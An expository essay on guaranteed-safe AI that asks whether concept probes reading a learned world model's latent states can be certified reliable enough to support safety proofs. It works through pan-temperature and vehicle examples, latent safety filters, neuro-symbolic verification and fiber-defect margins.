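# Learned concept probes in guaranteed-safety arguments: can their reliability be certified?

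## Background: safety proofs, learned world models and concept probes

A guaranteed-safety argument is a mathematical argument that an AI system will keep to a stated safety rule, provided that a given model of the world is right. Engineers already make such arguments for some aircraft controllers, using hand-written models in which every quantity has a name. Other AI systems use a model that a neural network has learned from camera images and other sensor data, and the quantities in that model have no names. To state a safety rule about such a model, someone has to find which of its internal patterns correspond to "overheated" or "a person is in the way". A common tool for this is a concept probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a human concept from the network's internal numbers. The safety proof then depends on the probe's reliability, and it is far from obvious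 that anyone can certify that reliability to the standard the proof needs.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" and builds the approach from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that world model. At best, this evidence is a formal proof that others can audit, but it may also be an upper bound on the probability of failure.

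For example, a robot arm at a kitchen hob might have to avoid overheating a pan and hitting a wooden block beside it. If an engineer writes the world model by hand, the state of the kitchen is a short list of numbers, including the pan's temperature $T$ and the distance $d$ between the arm and the block. The model has one equation for how $T$ rises with the burner setting and another for how the arm moves when the motors turn. The specification might require $T$ to stay below 250 °C and $d$ to stay above 2 cm at every moment. Each condition is a safety predicate, a statement about the world that is true or false of each state. The verifier has to show that, from any permitted starting state, the robot's controller never brings the kitchen into a state where either predicate is false.

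Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between the system's inputs and outputs, such as "if the camera image is black, the motors stop". It can't check whether turning up a stove burner is dangerous, because that depends on what happens to the pan, which is in neither the input nor the output.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the engineer forgot that a hob plate stays hot after the power goes off, the pan can burn even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect them. They also use a deliberately simple calculation to show how doubt about the model weakens the conclusion. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A policy that is provably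 safe in the model for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ this comes to about 0.90 over a hundred steps and about 0.37 over a thousand. The proof cannot supply $\epsilon$, so someone has to determine it by measuring the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer a world model that people can understand, and they rank a trained black-box simulator only one level above having no model on their scale of world models. But they concede that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model of very complex surroundings by hand, so a machine would have to learn it. A cluttered kitchen seen through a camera has some of that complexity. Engineers have equations for heat in a pan, but not for everything that might happen on a worktop.

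The main public programme that grew out of these ideas in Britain has turned towards software. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its £59m Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple, but dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications (software that controls physical equipment) in favour of cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, gives the end of 2027 as the programme's closing date. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists a cybersecurity call whose current round is open until 31 October 2026.

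### A world model learned from data

Dreamer, a well-known family of agents that learn to act inside a learned world model, uses a design called the recurrent state-space model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use the same design in a study of robot safety. They describe a world model as two learned functions:

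$$\text{encoder:}\quad z_t \sim \mathcal{E}(z_t \mid \hat z_t, o_t)$$

$$\text{latent dynamics:}\quad \hat z_{t+1} \sim p(\hat z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, for instance a camera image, and $a_t$ is the robot's action. The latent state $z_t$, or latent for short, is the list of numbers the model uses to represent the situation. The hat on $\hat z_t$ marks a latent that the model predicted before receiving the new observation. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws one value from the probability distribution given by the function.

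At each step, the encoder combines the new image with the earlier prediction and outputs a latent. The latent dynamics take that latent and a proposed action and predict the next latent, which the encoder corrects when the next image arrives. In one of the simulations by Nakamura and colleagues, a small car drives near an obstacle, and the encoder turns a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels (49,152 numbers), together with the car's heading, into 544 numbers.

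The model can also run without new images. Repeatedly feeding the predicted latent back into the latent dynamics with another action produces an imagined rollout, a chain of imagined latents that are not computed from real observations. A planner can use this to predict what ten more steps at full heat would do to the pan without taking those steps. A safety proof is mostly about the future, so the safety predicates have to be evaluated on imagined latents too. Errors build up along the chain. Nakamura and colleagues started their rollouts from encoded real observations and stopped each one after 25 steps, to keep the latents from drifting too far from the training data.

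None of the 544 numbers has a label, because training does not assign them meanings. During training, another network, called a decoder, rebuilds the image from the latent, and the training procedure adjusts all the weights to make the rebuilt images and the predictions more accurate. The training data does not label the pans, and the training error can be low even if no single coordinate represents temperature.

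Suppose we replace every latent $z$ by $Az$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. The decoder now applies $A^{-1}$ first, and the latent dynamics apply $A^{-1}$ to their input and $A$ to their output. Every reconstructed image and every prediction stays the same, and so does the training error, setting aside the constraints that a particular architecture puts on its latents. But each coordinate now means something different. Two training runs can therefore produce equally good models that spread the pan's temperature over their coordinates in quite different ways, if they represent it at all. This means that training doesn't fix which quantity in the model, if any, corresponds to the $T$ in the specification "$T$ stays below 250 °C".

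### How a probe is made

A probe is an attempt to get $T$ back, or at least to get back the one fact about $T$ that the specification needs. The usual recipe begins by freezing the encoder, which means that its weights no longer change and the meaning of the latents stays put. The engineer then collects observations for which the right answer is known by some other route. For the pan, a thermometer can record the temperature while the camera films, and each image gets the label "safe" or "unsafe" from the thermometer. The frozen encoder turns each image into a latent, and the engineer fits a small classifier from latents to labels. The simplest choice is linear:

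$$p(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

The vector $w$ has one weight for each coordinate of the latent, and $b$ is a constant. The probe outputs "safe" when $p(z)$ is at or above a chosen threshold, and "unsafe" otherwise.

Suppose the latent had just two numbers and the fit gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. A cool pan with latent $(0.9, 0.4)$ scores $1.8 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.9$, and a smoking pan at $(0.3, 0.6)$ scores $-0.5$. With the threshold at 0, the probe gets both right. A third pan, at $(0.7, 0.5)$, is too hot but not yet smoking. It scores 0.4, so the probe reads "safe" when the real state is unsafe, which is called a false-safe reading. Raising the threshold to 0.5 catches this pan and still lets the cool one through, but the robot will also stop needlessly for harmless pans that score between 0 and 0.5. A safety argument can usually tolerate needless stops, as long as the robot still cooks, but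 not many false-safe readings, so the threshold matters about as much as the fit.

Some probes are small neural networks. In the car simulation Nakamura and colleagues used one with two layers and 16 hidden units. If $\ell(z)$ is the classifier's score, they trained it to make this quantity small:

$$\text{mean over safe examples of } \mathrm{ReLU}(\delta - \ell(z)) \;+\; \text{mean over unsafe examples of } \mathrm{ReLU}(\delta + \ell(z))$$

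$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is a positive margin. With $\delta = 1$, the cool pan from the example adds 0.1 to the sum, the smoking pan 0.5 and the misread pan 1.4, so the misread pan accounts for most of the total. Without the margin, a useless classifier that gives every latent a score of 0 would bring the sum to zero.

In that study's car simulation, the labels required no extra measurement because the simulator tracks the car's true position; for a real pan, somebody has to fit a thermometer. Nakamura and colleagues trained the probe and world model together in their simulations, without freezing the encoder. They trained the world model first and the probe afterwards only in the experiments on a real robot arm. Joint training lets the labels influence what the latent contains, which may well help, but it also requires the engineer to know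 all the safety concepts before training the world model.

### The perception gap

Proving the probe correct would first require a statement of what "correct" means. For a program that sorts a list, that statement takes a line or two of logic: the output has the same items as the input, and no item is smaller than the one before it.

A camera image at ordinary high-definition resolution is about six million numbers, and nobody can write a formula over those numbers that is true exactly when a pedestrian is ahead. The formula would have to accept a person in a raincoat at dusk and a person half hidden by a van, but reject a life-sized figure on a poster. The perception gap is this lack of a formal statement of what sensor data must look like for a concept to be present. Without such a statement, a proof that a perception component is correct cannot start. Better tools for analysing neural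 networks do not close the gap, because even if an engineer understood every step of a classifier, there would still be no theorem to prove.

A concept can be properly defined in terms of the world, as in "a human body is in this lane within 30 metres", but connecting that definition to pixels requires a theory of how bodies, light and lenses produce images. A graphics simulator is such a theory in a loose sense. One could define the pedestrian images as all those the simulator draws from scenes with a pedestrian in them, and prove something about that set. The doubt would then be about whether the simulator is accurate.

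The pan is easier in one respect, because we can check with a thermometer whether $T$ is above 250 °C, whereas people can disagree about whether a man stepping off a bicycle is a pedestrian. But no formula over pixels picks out the images of pans above 250 °C, just as none picks out the images of pedestrians.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept the gap and suggest a way around it. They note that even when it is not possible to formalise correctness for a car's object detector, one can formalise safety for the car as a whole. The requirement "the car never touches a person" refers to positions, not pixels, so whoever writes the specification no longer has to define what a person looks like. The proof still needs some assumption about the detector, because how the car behaves when someone steps into the road depends on the detector's output at that moment. The problem is harder in a learned world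 model, where the positions themselves are available only through a probe. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention specification languages that can call a neural network as a predicate, so that a concept gets its meaning from training examples and needs no written definition. A concept probe can serve as such a predicate.

### Latent safety filters

Robotics researchers already use probes in this role. A latent safety filter is a component that checks proposed actions in a world model's latent space and replaces those it judges unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues built theirs for failures that are easy to see and very hard to write down as equations, such as spilling sweets out of an open bag. The method adapts Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory for finding the states from which failure has become unavoidable. It gives each latent a value:

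$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}$$

The score $\ell(z)$ comes from the probe and is negative for latents that it classes as failures. The second term is the highest value the robot can expect from any available action, averaged over the model's predictions $\hat z'$ of the next latent. Roughly, $V$ is the worst score the robot will meet even if it acts as well as it can from now on. Suppose the pan scores 0.4 now, but the hob plate has stored so much heat that even the best action leads to a latent with value $-0.2$. Then $V = -0.2$, which means that the pan is still fine but the robot can no longer prevent a failure. The filter leaves the robot's ordinary controller in charge while $V$ is positive, and otherwise hands over to a safety controller that picks the action with the highest value.

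In experiments, the filter detected unsafe states with an F1 score of 0.984 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It cut safety failures by 63.6% compared with a controller trained by imitation. On a real robot arm, people could steer the gripper freely and pull at an open bag of sweets while the filter corrected motions that would have caused a spill. The filter also worked with bag colours and backgrounds absent from its training data.

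All of this depends on $\ell$. If the probe gives a high score to a failure state, $V$ can inherit the mistake, and a safety controller that selects actions with high values may even steer towards that state. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution of the equation would give an assurance only with respect to the data behind the world model and the classifier; the robot does all it can to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". An exact solution is out of reach in 544 dimensions, so they train another network to approximate $V$. A formal guarantee for such a filter would have to cover that network as well as the probe and the world model.

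## Writing the probe into the proof as a premise

In a proof over a learned world model, the probe's score replaces the temperature $T$ used in a hand-written model. A verifier can compute the score of any latent exactly, but what it proves is then about scores. A conclusion about pans requires a further premise linking scores to pans, and this premise is easy to miss until someone writes out the whole argument.

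### The argument line by line

Let $x$ be the real state of the kitchen and $g(x)$ the observation in that state, such as a camera image. The encoder $E$ maps the observation to the latent $E(g(x))$. The probe $p$ scores that latent and outputs "safe" when the score is at least $\eta$. A function $h$ of the real state defines true safety, with $h(x) \ge 0$ when the specification holds and $h(x) < 0$ when it doesn't. For the pan, we can use $h(x) = 250 - T$. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) also writes the latent as $E(g(x))$, and it includes the history in $x$ when an encoder also uses earlier images.

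The argument has five lines:

1. On every latent trajectory that the world model allows, $p(z_t) \ge \eta$ at every step. The verifier proves this.
2. Whatever happens in the real kitchen, the latents $E(g(x_0)), E(g(x_1)), \dots$ form a trajectory that the world model allows.
3. So $p(E(g(x_t))) \ge \eta$ at every real step.
4. For every reachable $x$, $p(E(g(x))) \ge \eta$ implies $h(x) \ge 0$.
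5. So $h(x_t) \ge 0$ at every real step.

Line 2 is the familiar assumption that the world model is right. Line 4 is the probe premise, and the first three lines give no evidence for or against it. For example, a useless probe that gives every latent a score of 1 makes line 1 trivial to prove when $\eta = 0.5$. Line 3 still follows, but the pan can burn.

A probe that scores everything 0 has the opposite fault. It satisfies line 4 because it never classifies anything as safe, but line 1 fails at the first step and the robot stays switched off. Real probes fall in between, and raising the threshold makes line 4 easier to satisfy but line 1 harder. Raising $\eta$ from 0 to 0.5 keeps the misread pan in the earlier example from breaking line 4. But the verifier must now show that the score never drops below 0.5 on any allowed trajectory, and if a normal simmer scores 0.3, no such proof exists.

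Line 4 covers only reachable states, those the robot can get into from a permitted start under its actual controller. The probe therefore doesn't have to work on states outside that set, such as a pan of molten lead. But the premise also depends on the controller. If a new controller tilts the pans, the robot will reach states it never reached under the old one, and someone has to establish line 4 again for those states.

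Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, ask for something stronger. By their definition, a function $\phi$ of the latent certifies safety if

$$\phi(E(x)) \le h(x) \quad \text{for every reachable } x,$$

where their $E$ acts on the state directly, so that the camera is already part of it. The score may never overstate how safe the state is: if a pan scores 20, its temperature is at most 230 °C. The probe premise with $\eta = 0$ follows at once. The converse fails, because multiplying all of a good probe's scores by a thousand leaves every reading as it was and yet makes the scores overstate $h$. A probe that has only learned to sort safe from unsafe has scores in arbitrary units, so the threshold version is usually the one to ask of it.

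### A requirement on an image classifier

Now put the encoder and the probe in one box. An image $o$ goes in and a verdict comes out:

$$c(o) = \begin{cases} \text{safe} & \text{if } p(E(o)) \ge \eta \\ \text{unsafe} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is an image classifier, and line 4 requires that for every reachable $x$, if $c(g(x))$ is "safe", then $h(x) \ge 0$. A safety proof for a car that uses an ordinary pedestrian detector $d$, trained directly on pixels without a world model, has a requirement of the same form: for every reachable $x$, if $d(g(x))$ is "clear", then no person is in the path. Nothing in the requirement on $c$ indicates that $c$ contains a world model's encoder.

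The perception gap enters the argument through $g$, because $h$ refers to positions or temperatures and not to pixels. The weights of $E$ and $p$ are available, so anyone can compute the box's output for a given image. But $g$ covers everything that light, steam, lenses and sensor noise do between the pan and the image file, and nobody has written it down. Each photograph paired with a thermometer reading gives one value of $g$ and the matching value of $h$. With enough of these pairs, an engineer can test line 4 on many pans but cannot derive it, because the formula contains $g$, which has no definition.

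With a hand-written model, a detector translates pixels into a distance $d$ before the model uses them, and the proof assumes that this translation is right. A learned model's dynamics operate directly on latents, which aren't labelled as distances, and a probe translates them only when the specification is checked. The proof still has to assume that the translation is right, but the translation now happens between the latents and the specification instead of between the camera and the model.

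### Breaking the premise into parts

Line 4 holds exactly when every latent that the probe classifies as "safe" comes only from safe states. Let $S_z$ be the set of latents that no reachable unsafe state produces. Mootz and colleagues adopt a set of this kind from earlier work by Lutkus and colleagues. The premise is then that every latent that occurs and scores at least $\eta$ lies in $S_z$.

The first thing to check is whether $S_z$ is large enough to be useful. If a cool pan and an overheated one give the same latent, that latent is outside $S_z$, and no probe can approve the cool pan without also approving the hot one. A latent's fiber is the set of states that share it, and the next section is about measuring which states fibers mix together. Two different states can share a latent because the camera didn't capture the difference or because the encoder discarded it. Mootz, Amani and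 Akhavian point out that a second encoder can fix only the second problem.

Even if the latent holds the information, the probe may read something else. A probe that tracks smoke will agree with the thermometer on most pans but fail on a clean steel one that overheats without smoking. Its "safe" region then includes points outside $S_z$ that none of the engineer's test images covered.

If both of these were settled for every reachable state, line 4 would be proved. Finitely many labelled images cannot settle them, so in practice engineers retreat from "for every" to a rate:

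$$P\big(p(E(g(x))) \ge \eta \;\big|\; h(x) < 0\big) \le \delta$$

In words, when the pan is too hot, the probe reads "safe" with probability at most $\delta$. The conclusion in line 5 therefore becomes probabilistic, and the error budget has to cover both $\delta$ and the world model's mistakes. The probe's error rate also depends on the distribution of situations the robot encounters. The engineer measured it in one set of kitchens with one controller, and still has to show that the bound holds in the kitchen where the robot is deployed.

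So far there is nothing here that a pedestrian detector would not need as well, apart from the encoder's part in it.

### Imagined latents

Unlike a detector, which only receives camera images, a probe in a safety proof must also judge latents that the world model predicted, because the verifier examines those in line 1.

If line 2 held exactly, this would not matter, because the real latents would be among those the verifier checked, and a wrong reading on an imagined latent that no kitchen produces could not hurt anyone. But a learned model rarely satisfies line 2 exactly. It predicts a latent $\hat z$, the kitchen then produces $z = E(g(x))$, and the two are at best close. For the argument to hold, whenever the probe reads "safe" on the prediction, the state that actually follows must be safe.

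For small errors a safety margin does the job. The score of a linear probe changes by at most $\lVert w \rVert$ times the distance between two latents, so if $\hat z$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $z$, the verifier has to show

$$p(\hat z) \ge \eta + \lVert w \rVert\, \varepsilon.$$

The earlier toy probe had $w = (2, -1)$, which has length 2.24. Suppose each predicted step adds at most 0.02 to the error. Two steps ahead, the margin is about 0.09, so with $\eta = 0.5$ the prediction must score at least 0.59, and the cool pan passes because it scores 0.9. After 25 steps, the margin is 1.12, so the prediction must score at least 1.62, and even the cool pan fails. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian report that Lutkus and colleagues proved a result of this general kind for latent barrier functions, with a margin proportional to the error of the latent dynamics.

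A margin does not help when the prediction is wrong. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian note that world models are prone to hallucinations, and that a robot relying on predictions outside the training data can take unsafe actions. Their warning is about world models in general, not a measurement of how probes behave on imagined latents, but probes would likely suffer too. A linear probe returns a score for any list of 544 numbers, including lists that the encoder would never output and that are far from the probe's training examples. Suitable training examples are also hard to collect. To label an imagined latent, the engineer has to carry out the imagined actions and then read the thermometer, which is riskier for ten minutes at full heat than for a simmer.

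Looking less far ahead can lighten this obligation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a more conservative baseline controller. The verifier only has to show, over a horizon as short as two steps, that the advanced controller keeps the system in a region from which the baseline controller can still recover it. If two more steps would take the system out of that region, the baseline controller takes over at the next step. In the toy example, the shorter horizon makes the difference between a margin of 0.09 and one of 1.12.

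The filter that Mootz, Amani and Akhavian study goes further and uses no imagined latents in its safety check. Its classifier takes the current encoded latent and the proposed action, and predicts whether a backup policy could still recover after that action. The labels come from the outcomes of running the action and then the backup policy.

However, both designs change what $h$ means. Instead of recognising a pan that is too hot, the probe has to recognise whether the backup can still prevent overheating, which depends on how much heat the hob plate has stored. A camera may well not show that stored heat, even if it can show that a pan is too hot. Shortening the horizon therefore moves some of the difficulty from modelling the dynamics to recognising the concept.

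### Neural networks as predicates in a specification

Dalrymple and colleagues have a scale for safety specifications as well as one for world models. Level 4 of the specification scale is for specifications written in logic with uninterpreted neural components standing for human concepts, and a specification that calls a concept probe belongs there. The network is uninterpreted in the sense that, although its weights define it exactly, no statement in the specification connects that definition to the word "pedestrian".

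Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how to prove things with such a component inside the specification. Their running example is a car whose network must brake as soon as a stop sign appears. Since nobody can define stop signs in pixels, they train a second network to recognise them and let the specification refer to that. With $f$ for the network that drives and $s$ for the specification network, the property is

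$$\text{if } s(o) = \text{yes}, \text{ then } f(o) = \text{decelerate}, \quad \text{for every image } o.$$

Both networks are explicit functions, so this is now a precise mathematical claim. Xie and colleagues assign a variable to every neuron in both networks and constrain it to equal the neuron's output given the previous layer. They then add the negation of the property, which is that $s$ outputs yes and $f$ outputs something other than brake. A constraint solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds some, they describe an image that violates the property. If it proves that none exist, the property holds for every input of that size.

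Their experiments were deliberately small. For German traffic signs, they shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels and used ten classes. The network under test had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the specification network had three layers of 5. For every traffic-sign network they tried, the solver proved that whenever the specification network recognised a given class of sign, the network under test put the image in that class. They suspect the low resolution explains this success. For handwritten digits, the corresponding property failed in every case except one, in which the solver ran out of time. They had not trained the networks to satisfy the property.

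The successful proofs establish only that two networks agree. Where $s$ misses a real stop sign, the "if" part is false and the property holds whatever the car does. A specification network that always answered "no" would let the solver prove any driving network correct, just as the constant probe made line 1 trivial. Applying the theorem to real road signs requires the further assumption that $s$ recognises every real stop sign the car can meet, which is line 4 again.

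In the same work, Xie and colleagues make a second substitution, which bears on $g$. A solver considers all possible inputs, and most of these look like noise. To exclude such inputs, they add an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which does this well for images like its training data and badly for others. The property then applies only to images that the autoencoder reproduces with small error. The digit counterexamples found under this condition looked like digits, whereas without it the researchers could not find any that came close to the original data. In effect, one network stands in for the concept and another for the range of images that the camera could produce. The second makes counterexamples far more useful, but it also adds an assumption, since the theorem does not cover a real image that the autoencoder reproduces badly.

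Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't make the same systematic errors. Some of this protection is hard to carry over to a concept probe, because the probe reads the same latent that the planner uses. If the encoder leaves the stop sign out of that latent, neither the planner nor the safety predicate can account for it, and the proof still succeeds. Using a separate encoder for the safety check, one of the designs that Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compare, restores some independence.

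They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could publish reference specification networks. This is feasible for networks that read images but not for probes on latents, because a probe that fits one training run's latents is meaningless on another's. A regulator could instead publish labelled test scenes, and each developer would have to show how well its own probe does on them.

### Whether the move gains anything

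Critics can object that this approach moves the perception problem without solving it. They are logically right, because the premise has the same form as the requirement on a detector and must also cover imagined latents. The question is whether the problem is any easier to solve in this form.

The small size of the probe $p$ is not enough to defend line 4, which is about $p$ and the encoder $E$ together. A linear probe on a latent of 544 numbers has 545 adjustable values, which people can examine in a way that they cannot examine a large vision network. Later sections make use of this, since proofs about a network's weights are far easier for small networks. But explaining why a certain coordinate of the latent goes up when the pan heats requires examining the encoder, which is not small.

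Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about world models in general by pointing out that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that it is not clear the approach needs more contentious assumptions than its rivals, and that it makes them explicit and pushes for models that people can audit instead of black boxes. About half of this carries over to a learned model with a probe. The premise is explicit. It fits on one line, one reachable overheated pan that scores above $\eta$ refutes it, and an engineer can see from it which errors matter. A developer who trains a controller end to end and then tests it relies on a similar premise and may never write it down. But the probe premise is harder to audit. Someone who reads an equation for a cooling hob plate can notice that it leaves out stored heat, whereas finding a similar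 omission in the probe takes measurement, because reading line 4 would not reveal it.

The same defence also relies on sound overapproximation and runtime monitoring. A sound overapproximation is a model that may be vague but is never wrong. For example, it might put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the value. The probe premise already has this form, since it allows any number of false alarms. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop that drafted the original proposal, replied beneath the post that it is "risible" to call non-vacuous approximations of this kind feasible. He also thinks monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

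The second complaint seems to set too strict a standard for a conditional guarantee, since a monitor can check whether the guarantee's premises hold. But the proposed monitor compares incoming data with the model's predictions, so it checks only line 2, and those predictions can stay accurate even when the probe gives a false-safe reading. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues construct a system in which the latent model is exact and the latent signals always report "safe" while the real state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that uses only the latents and the actions can detect this.

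Another commenter on the same post asked how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. In the probe premise, this question concerns $h$. We can define "overheated" well enough with a thermometer and nearly define "in the path" with a tape measure, but no instrument measures "manipulated". Line 4 would therefore have an undefined term on both sides of the implication, and labelled examples would have to supply the term's meaning as well as the evidence.

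The disagreement that matters most in practice is about whether a probe stays reliable in deployment. Suppose a model predicts whether a diamond is still in its vault. The model is straightforward to train on cases that people can label. A sceptic will say that the worrying cases are the ones nobody could label, where it is hard to know whether the same internal quantity still means "the diamond is there". If that is the main difficulty, a proof that relies on the probe's reading contributes little.

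A defender can answer that the proof should claim only what the labels support. The developer has the true values during training, uses the model only in similar situations, and uses ordinary statistics to bound how often it errs there. Such a proof might still be useful. Suppose a network has learned the rules of chess from examples, and a verifier shows that a chess program cannot lose within $n$ moves under those learned rules. The rules are much easier to learn than good play, so this is better evidence than having people try to beat the program, since they may overlook a strategy. But a bound on the fraction of positions where the learned rules are wrong is only an average, and a program that searches hard for winning moves may find those positions.

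The chess example also makes the defence easier, because anyone can label any position by looking up the rules. Labelling a pan as overheated requires a thermometer, and the pans that matter most are those people are reluctant to heat. The defence's scope therefore depends on how closely the labelled cases resemble the cases in use, and on whether the latent retained the relevant fact.

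## Checking that the latent state contains the safety information

### Real states that share a latent

If the encoder maps a cool pan and an overheated one to the same latent state, every probe gives the same output for both, whether it is linear or a large neural network. An engineer therefore has to find out which real states the encoder has merged before evaluating the probe's accuracy.

Suppose the fiber of one latent, the set of real states that share it, contains steel pans at every temperature from 180 °C to 240 °C. With $h = 250 - T$, true safety on that fiber ranges from 10 to 70. A proof can still use the latent if it assumes a safety value of at most 10. If the fiber also includes pans up to 300 °C, the lowest value is $-50$, and a sound probe has to reject the latent even though many of the pans in the fiber are safe.

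Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work with the set $S_z$ of latents that no unsafe state produces. But membership in $S_z$ is a yes-or-no matter, and it doesn't say how much safety a merged fiber loses. Mootz and colleagues measure that loss. They pick a reference state $x_z$ on each fiber and define the fiber defect as

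$$D(z) = \sup_{x} \big( h(x_z) - h(x) \big),$$

where $x$ ranges over the reachable states on the fiber of $z$. The defect is the largest amount by which true safety can fall below its value at the reference state. With the 180 °C pan as the reference, it is 60 for the first fiber above and 120 for the second. A hotter reference pan would give a smaller defect but also a smaller $h(x_z)$, so the worst value on the fiber stays the same. States safer than the reference do no harm and don't count.

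### A failure that no monitor can detect

The system that Mootz and colleagues built to defeat every monitor of latents and actions consists of just two numbers, which change as follows:

$$\dot x_1 = c\,x_2 + u$$

$$\dot x_2 = -a\,x_2 + b\,x_1$$

The dot means rate of change, $u$ is the control input, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$, so $z = x_1$. True safety is $h = (1 - x_1) - \ell x_2$ with $\ell > 0$, so it falls as $x_2$ grows. Loosely, $x_1$ is what the camera shows of the pan and $x_2$ is heat that it doesn't show.

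Now suppose $c = 0$, $a$ is negative and the controller applies no input ($u = 0$). The hidden number no longer affects $x_1$, and it grows by itself. The latent model $\dot z = u$ is exact.

Two runs start at $x_1 = 0$, with $a = -1$ and $\ell = 0.5$. In the first, $x_2$ starts at 0 and stays there, so true safety $h$ stays at 1. In the second, $x_2$ starts at 0.01 and grows as $0.01\,e^{t}$, so $h$ reaches zero after about 5.3 units of time and then falls without limit. The latent is 0 throughout both runs.

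A certificate would have to give the latent 0 a single score that never exceeds $h$. In the second run $h$ eventually drops below any fixed number, so no certificate exists. A monitor that works from latents and actions receives identical inputs in the dangerous run and the harmless one, so at every moment it raises the alarm in both or in neither. A longer memory doesn't help, because the entire histories are the same. Comparing the predicted latents with the real ones doesn't help either, because the difference is zero in both runs. The only remedy is to change what information the encoder keeps.

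The construction needs three conditions, and dropping any one of them changes the result:

- The lost quantity is hidden from the latent for good. If $c$ is not zero, $x_2$ affects how the latent moves, and one can recover it as $x_2 = (\dot z - u)/c$. This may still be hard in practice. With $c = 0.01$, an error of 0.05 in the measured speed of the latent becomes an error of 5 in $x_2$.
- It is unstable. If $a$ is positive and $x_1$ stays bounded, the hidden number stays in a bounded band, and the proof can pay for it with a finite margin.
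- True safety is unbounded below along the fiber. If we replace $\ell x_2$ by $\ell \tanh(x_2)$, which never exceeds $\ell$, the function $\phi(z) = 1 - z - \ell$ is a valid certificate, although $x_2$ is as hidden and unstable as before.

Read strictly, the last condition rules out applying the theorem to most kitchens, because pan temperatures are bounded. But a proof faces the same problem if a pan can reach 400 °C while the latent stays unchanged, because the certificate's value for that latent would have to be $-150$.

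The second example in the same work is a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m to either side of the centre. An encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the cart's position and speed don't affect how the pole moves. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same pole motion. The cart started at rest in the middle of the track in the first run, and 1.5 m off centre and moving in the second. The latent histories were identical, but the first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left it at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

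Ordinary training gives little protection against such an encoder. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian cite a result by Toso and colleagues that an encoder can minimise the usual training objective, the error in predicting the next latent state, while discarding every unstable mode of the system. A low training error therefore doesn't rule out the worst case above.

### How much safety survives the encoder

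When the hidden quantity is better behaved, a proof about latents does carry over to the real system, but with a drawback. The derivation starts with a latent barrier function $\phi$, a score that is positive where the latent is safe. The controller chooses actions so that, according to the latent model, the score changes at a rate of at least $-\alpha\phi$ for a fixed $\alpha > 0$. The closer $\phi$ is to zero, the more slowly it can fall, and at zero it cannot fall, so within the model the score never becomes negative.

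The real latent does not move exactly as the model predicts. Let $\gamma$ be the largest difference between its real velocity and its predicted velocity, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $\phi$. The error can change the rate of $\phi$ by at most $L\gamma$, which gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\phi(E(x)) \;\ge\; -\alpha\,\phi(E(x)) - L\gamma.$$

At $\phi = -L\gamma/\alpha$ the right-hand side is zero, so the score can't fall any further. The first margin is therefore $\sigma = L\gamma/\alpha$. Lutkus and colleagues proved that once the score is at or above $-\sigma$, it stays there.

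Their demonstration uses two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six numbers, the position and heading of each vehicle, and the encoder keeps three: the position of one vehicle relative to the other and the heading of the controlled vehicle. An unmodelled disturbance of size up to 1 pushes the vehicles together. With $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$ the margin is 0.5, so the controller enforces a distance of 5, and in simulation the vehicles never came closer than 4.5. The researchers chose this encoder by hand to preserve the distance between the vehicles, so every fiber has a defect of zero and the margin has to cover only model error. They leave control from camera images to future work.

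For an encoder that does merge safe and less safe states, Mootz and colleagues add the second margin. Let $\bar D$ be the largest fiber defect over all latents that occur. Then at every moment

$$h(x) \;\ge\; h(x_z) - D(z) \;\ge\; \phi(z) - D(z) \;\ge\; -(\sigma + \bar D).$$

The first step is the definition of the defect. The second requires the designer to have calibrated $\phi$ so that it does not exceed true safety at the reference state of any fiber. The last step uses the margin for model error.

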